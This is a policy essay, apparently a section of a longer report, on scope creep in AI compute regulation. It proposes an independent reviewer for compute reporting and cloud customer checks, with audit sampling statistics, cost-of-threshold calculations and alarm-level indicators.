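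*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration can fairly answer that under a licensing system a company must obtain a licence before it acts, and that no law requires one here. But a request feels less voluntary after the government has shown that it can force a leading company to withdraw its products. A developer deciding whether to offer early access will take that into account, even if officials never mention it.

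The usual checks on the framework are weak. Congress did not vote on it, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the ordinary requirements for public consultation and from the main statute companies use to challenge federal agencies in court. The courts' limited role matters because they did much to restrain surveillance powers.

The administration was also refusing to release information about how the arrangement works, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of a model's dangerous abilities could help attackers. But the number of models examined and the length of any delays would be much less sensitive, and nobody outside government can establish a baseline without them.

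### Which changes are scope creep

Most of the changes so far were either open expansions or reductions.

| Change | Form of widening | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold stays at 10²⁵ as more models pass it | Threshold overtaken by technology | No decision |
| EU guidelines adopt 10²³ | Possibly new people | Administrative guidance |
| AI Office gains powers over AI systems | New agency | Openly legislated |
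| US customer checks extended from hacking to AI training | New purpose | Executive order, later revoked |
| US reporting duties of 2023 | None | Revoked |
| SB 53 replaces the approach of SB 1047 | None | Narrowed after a veto |
| RAISE Act amended | None for the definitions, though the regulator can add duties | Narrowed by open negotiation |
| Export controls extended to remote users | New people | Openly proposed, in a bill |
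| Export controls used to withdraw AI models | Probably a new purpose | Executive decision |

Whether the EU threshold is a case of regulatory creep depends on its purpose. If legislators wanted to cover every model above a certain level of danger, the rule is working as intended, however many developers can now afford to train such a model. But the Commission describes systemic risk as specific to the most advanced models, and under the Act the threshold should reflect the state of the art. By that standard, a threshold that tens of ordinary commercial models exceed has become too low. The Commission has not adopted a wider rule, but it has had the power to correct this one all along, so its delay is a choice.

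The use of export controls against Anthropic is the most serious candidate for creep, but also the hardest to judge. Governments have mainly defended these controls as a way to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, so using them to make an American company withdraw a product looks like a new purpose. But a model offered online to customers abroad is arguably an export, and a dangerous one might justify urgent action under the law as Congress wrote it. The models were back within three weeks, and a single use does not establish a practice. If the Commerce Department published its legal reasons, Congress could at least decide whether it meant to grant this power.

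## Designing an independent reviewer for compute reporting and cloud oversight

Proposals for rules on computing power generally include safeguards. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments leave consumer hardware and non-AI computing alone, and control compute only to prevent harms too large to compensate afterwards. They want regulators to review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, because such controls can become too loose or too strict. Their other safeguards include legal limits on what regulators may ask for, access to the courts, public reports, and inspectors general inside the regulator.

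This leaves the yearly review to the regulator itself. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, would also have the government evaluate its own scheme, with advice from a federal AI committee. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a later paper by Heim, Egan and others, proposes spot checks on cloud providers and a process for appeals.

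More recent work focuses on checking companies. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss licensed outside bodies that would test whether AI systems meet set criteria. They report that Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. California passed a law in September 2026 for approving verifiers, but it does not require developers to use one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a body to audit the auditors, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a body that would publish judgements on whether AI developers' accounts of who controls their systems hold up.

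A few proposals address the government's own conduct. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a US government project to build AI that matches people at every cognitive task, and recommends specialised auditors and a board that could block major decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examine how agencies use AI.

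Nobody seems to have proposed a permanent outside reviewer for the regulator that collects compute reports or oversees cloud providers. Anyone designing one has to infer the design from how reviewers have worked in other fields, mainly surveillance and counter-terrorism, where the agencies are much older and the powers more intrusive.

### What the reviewer would examine

The law should define the reviewer's mandate by what the government does, whichever statute it uses, so that the mandate covers every power to demand information about AI computing or to limit or stop it. Recent American chip controls show why. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights (the learned internal numbers) of the most advanced models. That May the department told its staff not to enforce the rule, though it remained in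 the regulations, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

A reviewer responsible only for the AI Diffusion Rule would have had almost nothing to review after that. Yet Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the government kept applying many of the same customer checks through agreements with individual countries and case-by-case decisions. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes licence conditions on exported chips that also restrict who may rent them remotely. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, would require more customer checks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The reviewer's mandate should therefore cover licence conditions, supposedly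 voluntary arrangements, and any transfer of the data to other agencies.

The review should also cover changes in what providers look for. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses automated monitoring of selected cloud users for signs of misuse, though it doubts that this would be legally or commercially viable at the required scale. If a government required such monitoring, it would extend providers' duties from identifying customers to watching what they do.

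A less obvious way to widen the rule is to change the profile of a suspicious customer. Egan and Heim suggest that providers report customers who match a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include a board with significant ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need. Officials could add warning signs without changing the compute threshold, so the reviewer needs to see the current profile and the customers who match it.

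The reviewer should have to say whether each power is still necessary, as the Australian Monitor does, as well as whether officials followed the rules. For a compute rule, the reviewer would identify the danger it addresses, judge whether the threshold still picks out the models that pose that danger, and consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

The last of these answers could change quickly. Sastry and colleagues describe possible hardware and software that would let a regulator check whether a computation complied with the rules without revealing anything else. If this worked reliably, the government would have a weaker case for collecting detailed records.

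The reviewer must also be free to conclude that a rule is too narrow, since better algorithms may justify a lower compute threshold. Officials worried about dangerous models would soon stop listening to a reviewer who could only recommend cutting rules back.

### Appointment and removal

A single reviewer can start work quickly and needs no quorum, though a vacancy stops the work. A board has more credibility with members of different parties and can publish dissents. Since compute rules so far apply to few companies, one reviewer is probably enough, provided the law names a deputy who takes over automatically if the post is vacant. A few technical advisers with the right to publish dissents would provide some of a board's benefits.

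The minister responsible for the regulator should not choose the reviewer alone. A legislative committee could approve the appointment. A single term of about seven years would avoid the British problem of a reviewer whose reappointment depends on the department under review. The law could also exclude people who have recently held political posts. A bill by Senator Tammy Duckworth would place such limits on nominations for inspector general (Pecorin, 2026, *Democratic senator's bill would prevent political appointees from serving as an IG*).

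Removing the reviewer should require a stated cause and the committee's consent. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it doubtful that this protection would survive for an official in the executive branch. This is the best reason to put the reviewer in the legislative branch.

### Access, secrecy and staff

The reviewer needs the raw reports from developers and cloud providers, not just the regulator's summaries, along with the regulator's notes on them and its requests to companies for more information. Egan and Heim want providers to keep records whenever they supply or deny computing power above the threshold. The reviewer should see the records of denials too, since a start-up that a provider turns away may never learn why. The regulator should also have to log requests that its own managers refused, a record that the FBI declined to keep for its most sensitive searches.

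The reviewer should pay particular attention to false alarms. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites research in which software distinguished types of AI workload with 95 per cent accuracy, and warns that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if providers report the results to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are reportable, and its software misjudges one job in twenty. The software would flag nine or ten reportable jobs and about 50 that are not reportable. If the reviewer saw only the cases that officials pursued, it would miss most of these mistakes.

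A right of access also needs a deadline. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a bill that would give American agencies and contractors 60 days to answer an inspector general. Anyone who missed the deadline without a valid reason could face suspension, dismissal or loss of a contract, and Congress would be notified.

Many of the records are sensitive. The checks that Egan and Heim propose would collect the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of a customer's owners and key staff. Reports on training runs could reveal a developer's plans to its competitors, and Sastry and colleagues warn that details of large data centres could help attackers.

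The reviewer can do most of its work without seeing the most valuable secrets. Order and billing details can often show whether a job fell under the rule, so the reviewer would rarely need code or training data, and it should never hold model weights. Staff could read files on the regulator's secure premises and take away only notes that a security officer had checked. The public report could give most figures in ranges and leave out company names, and legislators could receive a secret annex.

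Staffing the reviewer may be harder than protecting its files. It needs people who understand training runs and cloud billing, and most of them have worked for the companies concerned. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. The reviewer therefore needs to be independent of cloud firms as well as developers.

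A practical conflict-of-interest rule would prohibit current shares, consulting contracts and job offers, and impose a waiting period of perhaps two years before and after service. A lifetime ban on former employees would leave too few candidates. The rule should also count donated computing time as a financial interest, because an academic who relies on it is not independent of the cloud firm that provides it.

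### Publication and reply

The statute should fix a publication date and let the reviewer send the report straight to the legislature. The government could ask for deletions on security grounds before then, but an unresolved request should delay only the disputed passage. The reviewer would publish the rest on time and state how many passages were missing. This would prevent long delays like those in Britain without forcing anyone to publish dangerous details.

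The government should then have 90 days to reply to each recommendation separately. *Who Can Say No?* proposes judging AI developers' answers partly by whether they contain a named person, a date and a number. The same test could apply to ministers' replies. "We will consider reporting thresholds carefully" would fail, but a promise that a named official will publish the number of reported customers by 1 March would pass. Ministers could still reject any recommendation if they gave their reasons.

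If the government does not reply to the reviewer, freezing the rule at its current scope would be a better penalty than sending a letter of complaint or letting the whole rule lapse. Existing duties would continue, but the regulator could not lower the compute threshold, add reporting duties or share the data with another agency until the government replied. A letter is too weak, and a lapse is probably too drastic to be a credible threat, because ministers know that legislators will hesitate to remove protection against dangerous models over a late document.

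No government appears to have tried such a freeze. It would take advantage of the fact that governments pay most attention to oversight when they want new powers, as Australia's did in 2014. In a real emergency, the legislature could lift the freeze for a few months by a recorded vote. The freeze would not help when the government wanted to keep a power unchanged, so a missing reply should also automatically trigger a committee hearing.

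### American, British and European versions

The same office would need a different home in each legal system.

| | US, executive branch | US, legislative branch | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | A protected unit under the Commerce Department's inspector general | A unit in GAO | A new post created by the compute law | A new office modelled on the European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Appointment | The President appoints the inspector general, with the Senate's consent | The Comptroller General, who heads GAO | A minister, with the approval of a parliamentary committee | Parliament and the Council together |
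| Removal | The President can dismiss the inspector general | The Comptroller General; only Congress can begin removing the Comptroller General | A minister, with the committee's consent | The Court of Justice |
| Main weakness | Exposure to dismissal | No power to enforce its findings | A small office facing a government with a parliamentary majority | Requires an amendment to the AI Act |

An inspector general would be the more familiar choice in the United States, where legislators still propose new ones. Nextgov's *Sessions introduces bill to set up a new Treasury fraud watchdog* (2026) reports that a Republican congressman proposed a permanent inspector general for fraud at the Treasury. But an inspector general for compute would be as easy to remove as those Trump dismissed in 2025.

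GAO has already shown that it can examine this field. In May 2026 it decided that the Commerce Department's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that the announcement in effect suspended companies' obligations and was not a preliminary step in any formal process.

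The decision also shows the limits of this option. GAO issued it almost exactly a year after the department's announcement, and only because someone had requested it. GAO also does not enforce the law on submitting rules, as one of its lawyers explained when discussing a different case in Broadband Breakfast's *New BEAD Rules Subject to Congressional Review, GAO Finds*. And GAO faces political pressure even though it is part of the legislative branch. According to the Office of Rep. Comer's *Comer, Guthrie Review GAO's Intervention in CRA Process*, two House committee chairmen demanded documents from GAO after it published observations on vehicle emissions rules, a step they thought went beyond its role.

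GAO is still the better home for a compute reviewer, because the reviewer mainly needs to survive and publish. Congress could also build on a pending bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill would have GAO report every year on whether private verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The next section would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to developers. Congress could add the Secretary's use of compute powers, including those orders, to GAO's yearly report. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee in July, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it next year.

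The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an earlier draft from the same legislators, contains a section on the "federalization" of state laws on developing AI models. If a federal law displaced California's, the state's yearly review of its definitions could end too. Congress would then have a stronger reason to create a federal review to replace it.

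Britain could create the reviewer's post in the same Act as any future compute rule, as it did for state threats in 2023. It should not add the work to the terrorism reviewer's job, because that reviewer works part-time and has no technical staff. The National Audit Office is independent of ministers and could check how efficiently a regulator handled compute reports. But it would struggle to say whether the government needed the reports, because its governing statute does not entitle it to question the merits of policy objectives.

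The EU reviewer would sit outside the Commission, which otherwise reviews itself. Parliament and the Council already appoint the European Data Protection Supervisor together, and only the Court of Justice can remove that official. A compute reviewer with the same protection could report by 1 February 2029. Legislators would then have about three months to read the report before the deadline for objecting to the extension of the Commission's power over the threshold. Until the EU amends the Act, the European Court of Auditors could examine the AI Office's work, though it could not promise to do so every year.

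### How many files to open

Suppose a regulator holds several thousand customer files, and 5 per cent of them contain a violation, such as a demand for information that the law does not allow. A file picked at random has a 95 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that 59 such files are all clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 5 per cent. The reviewer's chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

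1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95.

Rarer violations require larger samples.

| Share of files with a violation | Random files needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 59 |
| 2 per cent | 149 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |

If all 59 files are clean, the reviewer can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the regulator's files contain a violation. But the true figure could be 2 or 3 per cent, which would mean dozens of affected customers among several thousand. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer misses one in five, the sample must grow from 59 files to 74.

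A reviewer can use a smaller sample when the regulator has few files, because each clean file drawn makes the remaining ones more likely to be faulty. If five of 100 files are faulty, a random sample of 45 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When only a dozen developers submit reports, the reviewer should read them all and sample only the customer checks.

Finding one violation is much easier than measuring how common violations are. In the first audit of National Security Letters, 17 of the 77 investigative files examined, or 22 per cent, contained at least one violation that the FBI had not reported. If the 77 had been a random sample, the true share would probably have been between about 14 and 33 per cent. With a range that wide, a reviewer could detect only a large change from one year to the next. To estimate a rate of about 22 per cent to within five percentage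 points, a reviewer would need roughly 260 files.

But the auditors chose those 77 files by judgement from four of the busiest field offices, which excluded small offices. Busy offices may have had more practice, or more pressure to cut corners. The range of 14 to 33 per cent accounts for chance variation in a random sample and cannot correct for how the auditors chose the files. Their method was still a sensible way to find out what kinds of problem existed.

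A compute reviewer should check a random sample of files to show how common violations are. It should also choose some files deliberately, such as those of universities, foreign customers and companies that complained, and report the two sets of results separately.

A random sample misses any case left off the list it is drawn from, and the FBI's own records were incomplete. The reviewer should therefore compare the regulator's list with the cloud providers' billing records, which show chip hours whether or not anyone filed a report. Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Sampling customers in that range would show whether officials had started asking about people the rule does not yet cover.

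For each file, the reviewer should record whether the demand for information was lawful and whether anyone used the information. Records of use provide evidence about whether the demand was necessary, which the National Security Letter auditors mostly lacked. Unused information can still be necessary, since a regulator may have to check many harmless customers to find a dangerous one. But if officials never consult most of what they collect, they should have to explain why they need it.

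### Objections

The office need not cost much. Egan and Heim compare their scheme with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which oversees American banks' customer checks. The network's 2024 budget was $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. At the same cost per head, a reviewer's office of ten would need about $6.5 million a year, although technical experts might cost more. That would be hard to justify for a rule that applied to five developers and had no cloud checks. A legislature could start with one reviewer and two engineers, and expand the office if the number of covered customers grew.

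The reviewer's independence could also weaken over time, because staff may hope for jobs at a cloud firm or grow close to the officials they see every week. Strict rules on financial interests help with the first problem but do little about the second. An outside auditor could re-examine a few of the reviewer's files each year, much as the Justice Department's inspector general found violations that the FBI's own inspectors had missed. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body that would dissolve after two years if no AI laboratory or fund has taken part. A government reviewer's existence should not depend on cooperation, because an agency could then get rid of the reviewer by refusing to cooperate.

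Leaks are a more serious worry, because each additional person who reads a secret file increases the risk. Having the reviewer read files on site reduces that risk but cannot remove it. The reviewer might also prevent some leaks by finding that the regulator collects information it does not need or keeps it too long. If the regulator cannot store customer records safely enough for one more cleared person to read them, it probably should not collect so many.

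Courts and auditors already do some of this work, but courts hear only the cases that people bring, and a customer may never know that a provider has reported them. Private verifiers examine companies, so they would not notice if a regulator expanded its demands. The Commerce Department's inspector general already audits export licensing, but the audit described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* considered whether the controls let too much technology reach China. An auditor looking for such gaps is unlikely to ask whether a control covers too many people. A compute reviewer should use these audits instead of repeating them.

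The hardest objection to answer is legitimation, because a favourable report could help a government defend a compute rule long after the rule had changed. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a private verifier's finding about an AI system should apply only to the version and conditions that the verifier examined. The same limit would suit a compute reviewer. Each approval would state the threshold, the powers in use and the number of customers covered, and would expire when any of these changed substantially.

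Ministers could still quote an expired approval, and many listeners would not notice. A government might also offer to create a reviewer in return for a lower threshold or wider cloud checks. Legislators should be wary of that bargain, because it would expand the rule before anyone had reviewed how existing powers were used. If they appoint the reviewer first, they can read at least one report before deciding whether to widen the rule.

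## Indicators that a compute rule is widening

For a reviewer's approval to expire when a compute rule changes substantially, somebody must decide in advance how to measure the change. By Koops's account, the changes to look for are changes in kind that those responsible have not acknowledged as needing discussion.

A single number rarely shows whether a compute rule is widening. A rule that grows from covering five developers to covering fifty may still serve the same purpose. If the tax authority looks even once at the regulator's list of large cloud customers, the list has a new use. Indicators therefore need to track both the rule's scale and the first instance of each new use. The annual report should also record who approved each change and where they explained it, so that readers can tell open expansion from creep.

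### Eight indicators

| Indicator | Formula | Data source | Baseline | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Entities covered ÷ number forecast for that year | Regulator's register, checked against cloud billing records | Yearly forecast published at adoption | One company may register several subsidiaries |
| Frontier share | New covered models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run ÷ all new covered models | Developers' reports | Share in the first year | One giant run makes every other model look small |
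| Threshold cost | Chip-hours needed to reach the threshold × price per chip-hour | Rental price indexes and measured chip speeds | Cost at adoption, adjusted for inflation | A chip shortage can hide a long-term fall |
| Original-purpose share | Data requests made for a purpose named at adoption ÷ all data requests | Regulator's log of requests | Purposes written into the law | Officials can describe almost any request as a safety matter |
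| Agencies with access | Number of agencies that can search or receive the data | Access logs and sharing agreements | Agencies named at adoption | One agency may informally pass data to others |
| Secondary uses | Number of times officials used reported data for another purpose | Case files read by the reviewer | Zero, unless the law allows some | Officials may not record where a lead came from |
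| Added duties | Duties that now depend on the threshold − duties at adoption | Statutes, guidelines and licence conditions | List of duties at adoption | One heavy duty can matter more than five light ones |
| Unanswered recommendations | Overdue recommendations without a specific reply ÷ all recommendations due a reply | Reviewer's public list | Zero | A reviewer who asks for little gets a good score |

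The original-purpose share covers what officials ask companies for, and secondary uses cover what officials do with data the government already holds. Both indicators depend on how precisely the law states its purpose. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) explains that purpose limitation in data protection law also depends on defining the purpose at the outset. If a compute law gives its purpose as "AI safety", nearly every later request will count as serving the original purpose. "Finding unreported training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP" would be a much better baseline.

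Officials also have to compare requests with the purposes in the law as first adopted, not as later amended. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a Chinese scheme for identifying AI agents, describes how an authority allowed to trace agents for serious crime could start tracing them for administrative infractions and civil disputes. Legal checks on each request do little to prevent this if legislators keep adding grounds for a request. The share of requests made for a currently permitted purpose could stay at 100 per cent while the law widens.

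The log should count the people and companies affected as well as the requests, since nine letters in one investigation produced the 2004 peak in the FBI's figures for National Security Letters.

Added duties can be hard to spot because they may be in other laws. A legislature could tie a procurement ban, a tax or an export licence to "models above 10²⁶ FLOP" without amending the original statute. The consequences of crossing the threshold would then grow even though the threshold had not changed, as happened with Australia's definition of a terrorist act.

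### The cost of reaching the threshold

The cost of a training run at the threshold shows who could soon come under the rule, so it can give earlier warning than a count of those already covered. The formula is

C = T ÷ (3,600 × F) × P

where T is the threshold in FLOP, F is the useful FLOP per second from one chip, and P is the price of renting the chip for an hour. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour.

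Suppose a chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the cost halves every 2.5 years, it falls to about $35 million after five years and $9 million after ten.

Current prices give a higher starting point. For the H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October index of actual transactions at $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. But the cost may fall faster than in the example. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling about every 1.7 years.

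| Assumptions | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour, halving every 2.5 years | $139 million | $35 million | $9 million |
| $2.74 an hour, 49 per cent yearly gain | $190 million | $26 million | $3.5 million |
| $3.53 an hour, 49 per cent yearly gain | $245 million | $33 million | $4.5 million |

Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs a tenth as much as reaching 10²⁶ FLOP. At the transaction price, it costs about $19 million now and would cost about $2.6 million in five years and $350,000 in ten, which many universities could afford.

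All three rows assume that chips run at roughly 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A developer who got half as much useful work from each chip would pay twice as much.

The projections also assume that rental prices follow the performance of newly bought chips, but lately they have not. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At the same chip speed, the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore rose from about $118 million to $163 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the shortage to a spike in demand from users of AI models and from companies that had just raised money.

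Newer chips do not necessarily get around a shortage. In late November 2026 the implied rental price of Nvidia's B200 was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a B200 would have to do about three and a half times as much useful work per hour as an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour to cost the same per unit of work. A regulator should therefore use the yearly average price of the cheapest suitable chip and not conclude from one expensive year that the rule has stopped widening.

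The formula leaves out salaries, failed runs and the experiments before a large run, so it understates what a developer has to spend. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) included staff and energy as well as hardware, and found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. The leading developers are spending more each year while the price of reaching a fixed compute threshold tends to fall, so a growing number of developers can reach the threshold while spending less than the leaders.

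### Forecasts and counts

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed the main thresholds by the end of 2028. They started with the total computing power available for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold growth they found in past training runs and another researcher's forecast of 3.4-fold growth, with that forecast weighted three times as heavily.

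They then assigned 40 per cent of this computing power to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the next two years. The rest went to running models, experiments and other work. To divide the training share among models of different sizes, they used a pattern from 2017–23, in which models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total. The largest model took between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. A computer program drew models at random from each size band until the compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times.

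| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP: median (90 per cent range) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP: median (90 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–23, and every actual count fell inside the predicted range. This is encouraging, but they built the model with data from the same years, so the check is easier to pass than a real forecast.

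Epoch AI's latest count, which runs to mid-2025, found 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be above it but probably aren't. The forecast was almost exactly right, since the midpoint between its medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. Only two models on the list were above 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with a midpoint of three or four. These counts are too early to test the forecasts for 2026 and beyond, when most of the growth should come.

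The institute's forecast for the higher threshold is similar. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a conservative scenario of 10 and an aggressive one of 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A count of models is also a poor guide to how many developers a rule covers. The 33 models on the list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If the same few companies keep releasing models, a rule can cover many more models while hardly widening. The coverage indicator should therefore be the number of developers, with the number of models reported alongside.

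Kumar and Manning point out that some models above 10²⁵ FLOP don't fall under the EU's rules because they are available only outside the EU. They add that companies that modify someone else's model might be covered without appearing in the forecast.

Outsiders' counts of models become less reliable further below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, the figure in the EU's guidelines, but only 156 met the criteria for the set of notable models used in its forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even compute estimates marked "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, and speculative ones by a factor of 30. A regulator that receives developers' own figures can count models much more accurately, and ought to publish the totals.

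### Why more coverage may be justified

A rise in the number of companies covered by a compute rule suggests that the rule has expanded beyond its purpose only if it was meant for the few most advanced developers. Otherwise, the number may be rising because more companies are doing something dangerous.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover an almost constant number of new models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. They note that whether this is better than a fixed threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or the amount relative to the frontier.

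Their figures also give a rough forecast of the frontier share for the EU's threshold. In 2025 about 14 of the 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or 64 per cent, would have been within a factor of ten of the largest run. In 2028 it would be 15 of 48, or 31 per cent. Subtracting one median from another is not exact, but the direction is clear. A growing share of the models the rule covers would be large only by past standards.

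Those ordinary models may still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Legislators who worried about an ability when one company had it may worry more when anyone can download it. However, Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is only weak evidence that the spread of these abilities has been harmless, because three months is a short time and people do not always notice an attack.

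A regulator who raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to limit the number of covered developers could later miss new models as capable as those the higher threshold was meant to catch. At the slowest rate of algorithmic improvement that Barnett cites, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ about two years later. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that frontier performance became available on a consumer graphics card within a year.

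A threshold tied to the frontier has the same fault. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest run grows fivefold in a year, in line with the trend since 2020, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would then be exempt, although it is no safer than an identical model released the year before. A developer's duties would also depend on the size of its largest competitor's training run, which the competitor might keep secret.

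The regulator should check every year whether the threshold is in the right place, which counts and costs cannot settle. It should run the tests for dangerous abilities that justified the rule on two samples, one of newly covered models and one of models just below the threshold. If few of the newly covered models have the abilities, the threshold is probably too low. If models below the threshold have them, the rule is missing some dangerous models. Both can be true at once because compute is only a rough guide to danger.

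### Alarm levels

When an indicator reaches its alarm level, the government should have to publish a new justification for the rule within 90 days, and a legislative committee should have to hold a hearing on it. Existing duties would continue in the meantime. The government would have to explain what danger the rule now addresses, why the change was necessary, and whether it would propose the rule in its present form if none existed. It could also argue that the rule should be wider.

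Legislators should choose the levels and baselines when they adopt the rule, before anyone knows which figures will be embarrassing. A government free to pick its baseline later will pick the convenient one. The FBI, for example, could compare its 2025 searches for Americans with 2023, when there were far more, instead of 2024, when there were fewer.

A sensible alarm level for the number of covered developers is the top of the forecast's 90 per cent range. If the forecast is sound, the number has about a one in 20 chance of exceeding that level in a given year. But a government could avoid the alarm by publishing an inflated forecast, so someone outside the regulator should make it. A second alarm should sound whenever the number has doubled since the last justification, even if the doubling was forecast. This alarm should have a minimum of perhaps ten developers, so that growth from two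 to four does not trigger a hearing.

The alarm for the frontier share could be set at one half. On the rough figures above, the EU's threshold would reach that point in 2026. For threshold cost, an alarm at a quarter of the original figure seems reasonable. At a 49 per cent yearly gain, the cost would take about three and a half years to fall that far, which is long enough for the regulator to have learned something.

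Changes in kind need a stricter standard. The first secondary use, or any new agency or duty, should trigger an alarm, because once the practice is established it will have defenders and a budget. An alarm would be a nuisance if legislators had already approved the change openly, so a recorded vote on that specific change should count as the justification.

These levels are matters of judgement, and no government has tried them. If they are too sensitive, hearings will become as routine as Britain's old votes to renew its terrorism powers. Legislators could reasonably loosen a level that had produced several pointless hearings, provided they applied the change only to future years and kept the original baseline.

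### A specimen annual table

Suppose a country's compute law took effect in 2027 with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and its reviewer is reporting on 2030. The figures below are invented, except for the cost, which comes from the calculation above at $2.74 an hour.

| Indicator | 2027 baseline | Alarm level | 2030 | Alarm, and explanation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 6 | More than 18, the top of the forecast range | 21 (forecast 12) | Yes; regulator mentioned the growth in 2029 |
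| New covered models near the frontier | 8 of 10 | Below half | 14 of 35 (40 per cent) | Yes; none |
| Cost of reaching the threshold | $190 million | Below $48 million | $58 million | No |
| Data requests for the original purpose | 40 of 40 | Below 95 per cent | 174 of 180 (97 per cent) | No |
| Agencies with access | 2 | Any addition | 3, with the tax authority | Yes; unpublished agreement |
| Secondary uses | 0 | Any | 4, all in tax inquiries | Yes; none |
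| Duties that depend on the threshold | 5 | Any addition | 5 | No |
| Recommendations unanswered after 90 days | 0 | Any | 0 of 6 | No |
| Newly covered models with a dangerous ability | 8 of 10 | Below half | 2 of 15 tested | Yes; none |
| Models just below the threshold with a dangerous ability | 0 of 10 tested | Any | 1 of 10 tested | Yes; none |

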